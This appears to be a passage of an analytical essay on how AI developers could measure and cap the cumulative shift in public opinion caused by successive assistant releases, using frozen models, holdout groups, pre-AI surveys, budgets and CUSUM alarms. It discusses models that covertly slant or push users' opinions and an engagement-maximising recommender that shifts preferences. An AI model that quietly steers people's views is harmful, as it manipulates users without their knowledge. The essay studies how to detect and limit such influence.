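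One reply is that most social change also happens without anyone choosing the total. Nobody chose how far attitudes to smoking or marriage have shifted, for example, and few people think that this alone makes the shift objectionable.

The reply is fair, but attitudes to smoking changed through millions of separate decisions, whereas a few companies choose the release rule for assistants and apply it again and again. A company that allows a shift of half a point per release has in effect accepted a possible shift of 5 points over ten releases, even if it never calculated the total.

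The argument that small shifts add up is strong when a developer approved ten releases only because each moved people slightly, since that reason doesn't apply to the ten together. The argument is much weaker when the developer approved them because people had changed their minds in response to accurate information, which is about as good a reason to accept the total shift as to accept each step.

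This argument gives a developer reason to find out the total shift in opinion and let others judge it, but that is weaker than a reason to stop, because the argument can't show that the total is unacceptable. For catastrophic risks, Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Nearly everyone would accept that some chance of a pandemic is too high, even if they disagree on the figure. There is no comparable level for shifts in opinion. A 10-point shift on a carbon tax is not a catastrophe, and some people would welcome it.

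### When everyone watches everyone else

The other argument against relative standards is that if every company sets its limits by looking at its rivals, the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry, as Williams and colleagues put it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that a company might act recklessly merely because it expects its competitors to.

Companies can loosen their limits simply because they expect others to. Suppose three companies all consider 1 point a sensible limit on the influence of a release, but each will match the loosest limit it expects from the others. If they all expect 1 point, the limit stays there. If each hears a rumour that another company is about to allow 3, they all move to 3, which makes the rumour true even though none of them wanted the looser limit.

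*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could grow exponentially if developers use existing models as the baseline while the number of models rises every year. Its main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. The exponential growth doesn't carry over to public opinion, since support for a policy can't exceed 100%. The problem with recall does, even for closed models, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo its effect on people's opinions.

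Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks comparison can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's policy also commits it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safety measure if the cost is comparable. Companies sometimes act without waiting for each other, as when Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

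These are counterexamples to the idea that standards can only fall. But a company that copies its best competitor can only do as well as that competitor. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers and finds that a company which adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

The slide is harder to predict with opinion. Safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks cost money, so a company under pressure has an obvious reason to cut them. With opinion, the pressure would have to come from users. If people prefer assistants that sound confident and take their side, a company that avoids building them may lose customers to its competitors. But different companies might flatter different groups, and average opinion could then stay the same while the groups move further apart.

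### Steering people back

Using a fixed reference to set penalties is riskier than using it only for measurement. Suppose support for a policy was 50 points in the old survey and is now 54, and a regulator fines a developer for each point of difference. The developer could reduce the fine by building a more balanced model, but it could also halve the fine by building one that quietly argues people back down to 52.

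This is the offsetting problem from research on agents, applied to people's opinions. Under this rule, the developer would gain by undoing the effects of its own slant, which would be bad enough. It would also gain by reversing opinions that people had formed after a recession, or by reviving their belief in a conspiracy theory that a chatbot had talked them out of.

Using the world without assistants as the reference, where support would be 51, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the developer would still gain by pushing support down by up to 3 points. Adding a counter-slant would be a second attempt to influence people without their knowledge, whereas if the developer only removes the original slant, some of its effect will fade by itself and people will keep whatever they still believe on reflection.

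The prior-model baseline does well here. If a new model moved support from 54 to 52, its step effect would be −2, and a penalty on the size of that effect would apply to the developer. The stepwise baseline for agents does well for the same reason. Both protect the opinions people hold now, including any that earlier models produced.

A fixed reference can avoid the bad incentive too, if it fixes the comparison rather than the opinion. A developer could compare people who have talked with each model to people who have talked with none, as in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. If public opinion stood at 54, a model that argued people down to 52 would score 2 points of influence, the same as one that argued them up to 56. The penalty would apply to pushing in either direction, whatever the current state of public opinion. The objection therefore rules out rewarding developers for restoring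 old opinions, but not fixed references in general.

### Two questions

Much of the disagreement disappears when a developer uses separate comparisons to decide whether to release a model, which depends on what will happen from now on, and to measure how far assistants have moved public opinion so far. In the running example, the step effect of 0.2 points answers the first question and the cumulative shift of 3 points answers the second, so the two figures don't conflict.

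Anthropic has made a similar separation for catastrophic risks. In its earlier policy, it promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind careless ones. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months, on a separate schedule from its releases, and has committed to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal share is small. If marginal reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

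Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they prefer it to keeping the pledge and relying on its escape clause, which would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its marginal contribution was small even when it wasn't. The policy doesn't cover gradual changes in opinion, but a developer could copy the arrangement by running a trial against the predecessor at each release and estimating the cumulative shift once a year.

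Under that arrangement, people who think release decisions should depend on the difference between the new model and the old one have no reason to disagree with people who want to know the total effect. Estimating the total is less of a burden because nobody has to do it for every release. People who don't think the opinions of 2022 have any authority can accept a published figure for the distance from them, since publishing it doesn't imply that people should return to those opinions.

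The dispute about rivals remains, because it concerns what a company may release and who is responsible for the result. The two questions also remain linked in one way. Suppose the harm from a shift in opinion grows with the square of its size, perhaps because fewer people are left to argue the other side as the shift grows. The first point of shift then does 1 unit of harm, and the tenth does 100 − 81 = 19. A developer deciding on its next release would still be right to compare the new model with the old one, but it would need to know how far opinion had already moved to tell whether another point would do 1 unit of harm or 19.

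## Fixed anchors and limits on total change

A developer needs a fixed anchor to find out how far opinion has already moved. It could keep an old model unchanged, include people who don't talk to an AI in every trial, or keep some users off new models for years. It could also repeat surveys from before AI assistants existed, or calculate what opinion would be without them. None of these anchors reliably measures the total shift, but their errors differ, so a developer learns more from several than from one.

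### An old model kept unchanged

An old model is the easiest anchor to set up. The developer keeps one version unchanged and, at every release, asks that version and the new one the same questions, or randomly assigns people to talk to one or the other. In the example of ten releases that each add 1 point, comparing the tenth model with the first would show a difference of 9 points.

Comparing a new model with a frozen earlier one measures only the change since the frozen model, not the total change since before AI. If OpenAI had frozen the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the comparison would have missed the roughly 8 points by which that version already moved people. If five successive models were identical, comparing the fifth with the first would show no difference, even if each of them moved opinion.

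Kaplan recommends first comparing a model with itself, and he took two more steps to make such before-and-after comparisons trustworthy. For most of his tests, he worded each question in six ways so that the result didn't depend on one phrasing. He also used the copies he had trained on harmful advice to learn how large a change had to be for the test to detect it.

Kaplan tested traits such as whether a model accepts being stopped, not political views. A developer could adapt the method by training a copy of the frozen model to lean a known distance towards one side and checking that the test detects the lean. In Kaplan's preliminary run across seven traits, the overall score didn't move, although two traits had clearly shifted. Similarly, a developer that averaged over 50 policies would see a 10-point shift on just one of them as a change of 0.2 points.

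The grader has to stay the same too. If an AI judge scores the answers, its biases cancel out only if they affect both models' scores equally. A developer that upgrades the judge therefore needs to have saved the old answers so the new judge can regrade them.

Outside researchers often can't keep a model unchanged. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A company can update a model without changing its name, and once it retires a model, outsiders can't run new trials with it. Anyone can keep a downloadable model permanently, but it may not have been widely used.

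Even a model that is preserved exactly becomes outdated as the world changes. Someone who talks to a 2024 model in 2030 may notice that it can't name the current president, and trust it less. The newer model would then look more persuasive partly because it is up to date. Giving both models the same summary of recent events would help for a while.

### A control group in every trial

Comparing a model with a non-AI control, such as Google DeepMind's flashcards, reveals steady influence that a comparison with a frozen model misses. One trial measures the effect of one more conversation, but a developer can add up the results of many trials.

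If the developer could measure each model's full effect on public opinion while it was in use, compared with switching assistants off for that period, it would be measuring the blips described earlier. These effects add up to the cumulative shift as long as the trials account for how much of each effect lasts. In the example where every model has a stance of 70, the first three periods contribute 2, 1.8 and about 1.6 points. Their sum, about 5.4 points, equals the total shift in public opinion.

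In practice, a trial covers only a conversation or two, and the control group may use AI during it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of online workers used a language model after researchers had asked them not to. If 24% of a control group consulted an assistant that moves people by 10 points, the group would move by 2.4 points on average, and the measured effect would fall to 7.6 points.

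The pretreatment problem remains even among people who follow the instructions. Rilla and colleagues call this residual spillover and cite evidence that brief use of a language model can make people's later ideas less varied, and that spoken language has changed since ChatGPT's release. Even if a developer keeps the control group's cards the same for ten years, the people reading them will change.

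*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as a fixed reference, alongside a control group. In these polls, organisers survey people before and after they discuss an issue in a structured setting with balanced information. Conversations with language models changed people's opinions significantly compared with the control group, and the changes were positively correlated with those in the polls.

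To use this reference, people have to agree that the polls are a fair way to change minds, but not on which opinions are right. However, a correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between a model's effects and the polls' effects. A model that moved people in the same directions as deliberation, but three times as far, would have a perfect correlation. So would a model that reproduced the polls' results and then added 5 points to every answer. A developer using this method to track drift would also need to report the size of the differences.

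### People kept on the old version

A holdout group consists of people whom a company keeps on an old version of a product, or without the product, to measure long-run effects. Twitter created one in 2016, when it began using an algorithm to choose and order the posts on people's home timelines. It randomly selected 1% of users worldwide and left them with the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Twitter also added a random share of new accounts to the group, so that it didn't consist only of long-standing users.

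*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of users who had the new timeline. It measured how much more likely people were to see a party's posts on the new timeline than on the old one. In Canada in 2020, the algorithm increased the reach of Conservative politicians' posts by 167% and that of Liberal politicians' posts by 43%. In six of the seven countries studied, the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing one. Among individual politicians, the study found no significant link between party and the increase in reach.

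By then, the algorithm had been running for four years. If Twitter had compared each update only with the last, it could have missed an advantage that was there from the start. But Huszár and colleagues measured only which posts people saw, so Twitter would have had to survey both groups to learn whether opinions had changed.

The holdout group also wasn't fully isolated. Its members saw posts that people with the new timeline had found and shared, so the study probably underestimates the algorithm's effects. Holdout members also still got algorithmic recommendations elsewhere on the site, for example in search results and notifications. Twitter had also used the measured difference between the groups to improve the algorithm being studied.

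An AI developer could copy the design by keeping some users on an old model. Even one per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is 12 million people. The developer couldn't keep them away from assistants altogether, because they could open a rival's app. They would also miss whatever is better about the new model, including safety fixes, so the experiment would be easier to defend if the developer asked for their consent and set a time limit.

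The starting date of a holdout group matters most. Twitter set up its group when it introduced the algorithmic timeline, so the original members had never used it. If an AI company sets up a group now, its members will already have used several generations of models, and the company can use the group to measure only what happens from now on.

### Surveys from before AI assistants

Old surveys are the only direct record of opinion before people had AI assistants. Pollsters can ask the same questions again, in the same way, and compare the answers. In the running example, this comparison gives the full 4-point rise, including the 1 point that had nothing to do with AI. Researchers can also study only the topics that the old surveys covered.

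Even small changes in a question's wording can invalidate a comparison over time. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who use chatbots has risen substantially since summer 2024, to about half. But the earlier surveys asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Some of the difference between the figures may therefore come from the new question.

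The meaning of a question can also change while its wording stays the same. Gottfried and colleagues asked how confident people were that the US government would regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 percentage points, to 74%, among Democrats. A likely reason is that the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, so people were judging a different government. The share among all adults rose only from 62% to 67%, which doesn't show how much opinion shifted within each party.

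A newer problem is that AI may answer online surveys. In one of their pilot studies, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, and some of the answers were obviously machine-written. In the main study, they blocked copying and pasting and added other checks. Only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, but some who passed every check still gave nonsensical answers.

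Survey answers generated by AI can look exactly like AI's influence on the public. Suppose people's opinions still average 50, with a standard deviation of 25, but a fifth of the answers now come from an AI that always answers 60. The survey would show an average of 52 and a standard deviation of about 23. Opinion would seem to have shifted and become more uniform, although nobody had changed their mind. Interviewing people by phone or in person avoids most of this problem, if the original survey used the same method.

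### A calculated world without AI

To separate AI's effect from other influences, researchers can estimate how opinion would have developed without AI. Economists often study a policy's effect on one country or region with a method called synthetic control. They look for a weighted mix of other places that followed the same path before the policy began, then use that mix to estimate what would have happened without the policy.

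Suppose average support for the policy in one country had always matched the midpoint between two others, where hardly anyone uses assistants. Support is now 54 in the first country and 50 and 52 in the others. The estimate of support without assistants is therefore 51, and the estimated effect of assistants is 3 points. But if assistants had already raised support by 1 point in each comparison country, the midpoint without assistants would be 50, and the true effect would be 4 points. As assistants spread everywhere, this method increasingly measures the effect of using them more than the comparison countries do.

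Researchers who study recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, have tried to model each person instead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how people's preferences would change if they could see everything and choose freely. Nobody can do that, so they approximated it with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the resulting changes natural preference shifts, and compare their choice of reference to the choice of baseline in research on AI agents' side effects.

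The method first trains a model on records of what people saw and what they chose, so that it can predict how their preferences will develop. It then simulates the same people using the random recommender and the one under test. The distance between the two outcomes is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

where xₜ is the item a person chooses at step t under the tested recommender, uₜ describes the person's preferences at that point, and vₜ describes the preferences the person would have had with the random one. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives how much the person values it, and E is the average over possible outcomes. D is large when people enjoy what they choose but wouldn't have enjoyed it had their preferences developed naturally.

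Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, but −1.09 by their natural preferences. They trained a second recommender with a penalty for moving users away from both their natural and their original preferences. It scored 5.28 by current preferences and 4.57 by natural ones, so it produced about 30% less engagement but had far less effect on what users wanted.

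Those scores used the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody has for real people. When the researchers trained and scored recommenders with their learned model instead, it still ranked them correctly. But it gave the unpenalised one a total score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A developer could use a model with errors like that to help choose between two versions of an assistant, but not to determine whether the public had moved by 3 points or 6.

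An assistant also has no obvious equivalent of the random recommender, because nobody would use a chatbot that gave random answers. A developer might substitute ordinary search results, but many of those now begin with an AI summary.

### When almost everyone has been exposed

Most of these anchors depend on finding people whom AI hasn't influenced. In *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 51% of people across six countries said they used an assistant such as ChatGPT every week. In the past week, 38% had used one to get information, up from 11% in 2024, and 57% had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine.

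Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that in February 2026, 51% of U.S. adults said they didn't use chatbots and 24% used them daily. Not all of that 51% can serve as a comparison group without exposure to AI, because Gottfried and colleagues found in the same survey that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results. Since 51% and 60% add up to 111%, at least 11% of adults must read the summaries without using chatbots. At most 40% could have avoided both.

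Using AI directly for politics is much less common. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults do this. In the six countries Simon studied, 9% used AI for news each week. Developers therefore still have time to compare people who ask AI about politics with people who don't.

However, chatbot users and non-users also differ in other ways. Roughly three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with about four in ten or fewer of those under 50. Researchers can adjust for age, but six in ten non-users say lack of interest is a major reason they don't use chatbots, and uninterested people may differ politically from users for reasons that surveys don't record.

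The group of non-users also changes as people leave it. Suppose young people average 60 on the policy and old people 40. If half the non-users are young, the group averages 50. If most of the young non-users then start using chatbots, so that only a fifth of the remaining group is young, the average falls to 44 without anyone changing their mind. To avoid this, researchers would need to follow the same people over time. The group may not shrink quickly in the United States, where about seven in ten non-users say they are unlikely to start within a year.

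People who never use AI still hear from people who do. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated this on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with an AI editing some users' posts. When the AI edited posts for 60% of users, average opinion across the whole network shifted by up to 8.9 times as much as it would have from a single round of editing.

Their model also shows how a holdout group could fail completely. In the earlier example, an AI edits every post and average opinion rises from 50 to about 54.7. If the AI instead edits the posts of only 60% of people, chosen at random, everyone reads the same mixture of edited and unedited posts, so everyone ends up at about 53.5. A company comparing people who have the editing tool with people who don't would find no difference, although the tool had moved both groups by about 3.5 points.

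No standard correction can fix this, because the amount of spillover depends on who talks to whom. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found in a simulation that a neutral model had a considerably stronger effect in groups of similar people than in mixed ones.

One remedy is to hold out whole towns or regions, so that most of the people someone talks to are in the same group as them. That makes a trial much less precise, because people in one town tend to share experiences and opinions. Suppose a trial covers 20 towns with 10,000 people in each, and 1% of the variation in opinion comes from differences between towns. The 200,000 participants would then give about the same precision as 2,000 people chosen individually.

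### A budget for total change

An anchor only measures change, so to prevent the ratchet problem, a developer also needs a rule that responds to the total change. Such rules are common in other fields, but applying them to AI's effect on opinion is a suggestion, not an established practice.

The simplest rule is a budget for total change. In differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, each publication uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. A developer could similarly allow its models to move opinion on any one policy by at most 5 points in total. In the example of ten 1-point releases, the first five would use up the budget and the rule would block the sixth. Smaller steps would use up the same budget more slowly, so if each release moved opinion by a quarter of a point, the rule would block the twenty-first.

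The developer has to decide whether movements in opposite directions cancel. If they do, it could regain room in the budget by releasing a model that pushes people back, which is the offsetting problem again. If they don't, measurement errors use up the budget. With 300 people in each group, two identical models would typically appear to differ by about 1.6 points, so ten trials would add about 16 points to the total even if no model had an effect. With 10,000 people per group, ten trials would still add almost 3 points.

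The developer should count each model's full effect, compared with a non-AI control, against the budget for as long as the model is in use. If it counts only step effects, a series of identical models uses none of the budget. When full effects count, an old model keeps using up the budget until the developer changes or retires it. Blocking the next release wouldn't stop this, so the limit has to apply to the model people are already using.

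A budget is also hard for one company to keep if its rivals have none. The Frontier Model Forum makes this objection to fixed standards for catastrophic risk, saying they could hold back one developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Separate budgets can add up too. If three companies each allow a shift of 5 points, the opinions of someone who uses all three assistants could shift by 15.

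### An alarm for small steps

Factories have long had to notice when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment, even though each item it makes looks acceptable. A common tool for this is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let xₜ be the measured effect of release t. Starting from S₀ = 0, the developer calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and investigates when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is an amount that the developer ignores at each release, so that random errors don't build up. The sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later rise. A second sum, with −xₜ in place of xₜ, watches for movement in the other direction.

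Suppose the developer tests each of the ten releases on 10,000 people per group, with an allowance of 0.5 points and a threshold of 2. The true effect is always 1 point, but the measurements vary a little.

| Release | Measured effect | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.4 (alarm) |

All five releases would pass the earlier equivalence test, which has a margin of 2 points either way. The alarm goes off at the fifth release, when opinion has moved by 5 points, so the developer can investigate the shift before the other five releases.

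The method can't make up for small trials. With 300 people per group, chance alone would set off this alarm at the first release about 11% of the time. To limit false alarms to about one in 100 releases, the developer would have to raise the threshold to around 9 points, and would then need about 15 releases, on average, to detect the 1-point steps.

The allowance also lets slow drift go undetected. With k at 0.5, forty releases that each shift opinion by a quarter of a point could move it by 10 points without the running sum building up. A smaller allowance would catch this drift, but only with larger trials. An alarm is therefore better for early warning than for enforcing a limit on total change.

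### Going back to the anchor

A developer that can't run a full comparison for every release could compare most releases only with their predecessors, and compare every few releases with the fixed anchor as well. Google DeepMind's rule of measuring improvement from the last fully assessed version does part of this, but that version changes after each full assessment.

Drift is limited even between checks against the anchor. Suppose each release may differ from its predecessor by up to 0.5 points, and every fifth release must also be within 2 points of the anchor. After a release passes that check, each of the next four could move opinion by another 0.5 points, so opinion could be at most 4 points from the anchor. This assumes that measurements are accurate and that effects don't grow later.

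A fixed anchor no longer limits total change if the developer replaces it with the latest model at each check. With a check every five releases, a 2-point limit would then allow up to 16 points of change over forty releases. When an anchor becomes too old to use, the developer should test it beside its replacement in the same trial and include the difference in every later comparison. If the new anchor is 3 points from the old one, later comparisons start at 3 instead of zero.

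The next table applies each rule to three earlier examples: ten steps of 1 point, identical models with a stance of 70, and models that each aim for the latest public average but land 5 points too high. It assumes perfect measurements over each full period, a budget of 5 points, and the same alarm settings as before.

| Rule | Ten small steps | Steady influence | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
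| Budget, charging step effects | Blocks the sixth release | Never triggers | Charges under 0.5 points while opinion moves 5 |
| Budget, charging effects against a non-AI control | Blocks the sixth release | Exceeded in the third period | Exceeded in the eleventh period |
| Alarm on step effects | Fifth release | Never triggers | Never triggers |
| Alarm on effects against a non-AI control | Fifth release | Second period | Never triggers |
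| Comparing stances or effects with the frozen first model at releases 5 and 10 | Finds 4 points, then 9 | Finds 0 both times | Finds a stance 2 points higher, then 4.5 |
| Repeating a pre-AI survey at releases 5 and 10 | Finds 5 points, then 10 | Finds about 8 points, then 13 | Finds 2.5 points, then 5 |

The survey detects all three kinds of drift, but only because AI is the only thing that moves opinion in these examples. The budget measured against a non-AI control also detects all three, and it would not attribute opinion changes caused by a recession to the models. The alarm misses the drift in the moving-reference example because each period adds exactly 0.5 points, the amount the alarm is set to ignore.

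### A programme that a developer could run

A reasonable programme would use cheap tests often and expensive ones rarely. The sizes and prices below are illustrative and are based on the same spread of opinion as before.

- **At every release,** the developer asks the new model, its predecessor and a frozen model the same political questions, with the same judge. This needs computing time but no participants.
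- **Twice a year,** it runs a trial with four groups of 3,000 people, who talk to the current model, talk to the frozen model, read a fixed set of arguments, or do neither. The difference between any two groups would be accurate to about 1.3 points either way. The developer contacts everyone again after a month.
- **Over each year,** it follows 20,000 users who have agreed to take part. Half get new models as usual and half stay on last year's. With no dropouts, the difference in their opinions would be accurate to about 0.7 points.
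- **Once a year,** an independent pollster asks 5,000 people questions from before 2022, by the original method. If the old survey was equally large, the change since then would be accurate to about 1 point.

The two trials would need 24,000 people a year, less than a third of the number in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. If each participant in the trials and the holdout study costs $10 and each survey interview costs $50, the payments would total about $690,000 a year, not counting staff. The people kept on last year's model would also be at a disadvantage, and money may not fully make up for it.

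Larger trials wouldn't improve the estimate of the total by much. The earlier estimate was that political conversations move average opinion by 0.2 points, and an error of 1.3 points in the trial would change that result by less than 0.03. But the estimate relies on a guess that one user in twenty has such a conversation. If the true share could be anywhere from one in fifty to one in five, the effect could range from 0.08 to 0.8 points. A developer would learn more by counting political conversations, with proper privacy protections, than by doubling the number of participants.

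For each policy, the developer would publish a limit on the total change in opinion and count the estimated effects, measured against a non-AI control, toward that limit. Exceeding it would lead to an outside review and the removal of any slant in the model. Moving people back to their old opinions would not reduce the total.

Researchers and companies have tried most of the measurements separately. The combination, the budget and the alarm remain untested for public opinion.

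The annual survey and the trials may well disagree. If the survey showed a 10-point rise but the trials accounted for only 1 point, AI could still have contributed to the other 9, since people might have picked up AI-shaped opinions from one another. To test this, the developer could release its next model in some regions a few months before others and see whether opinion moved there first.
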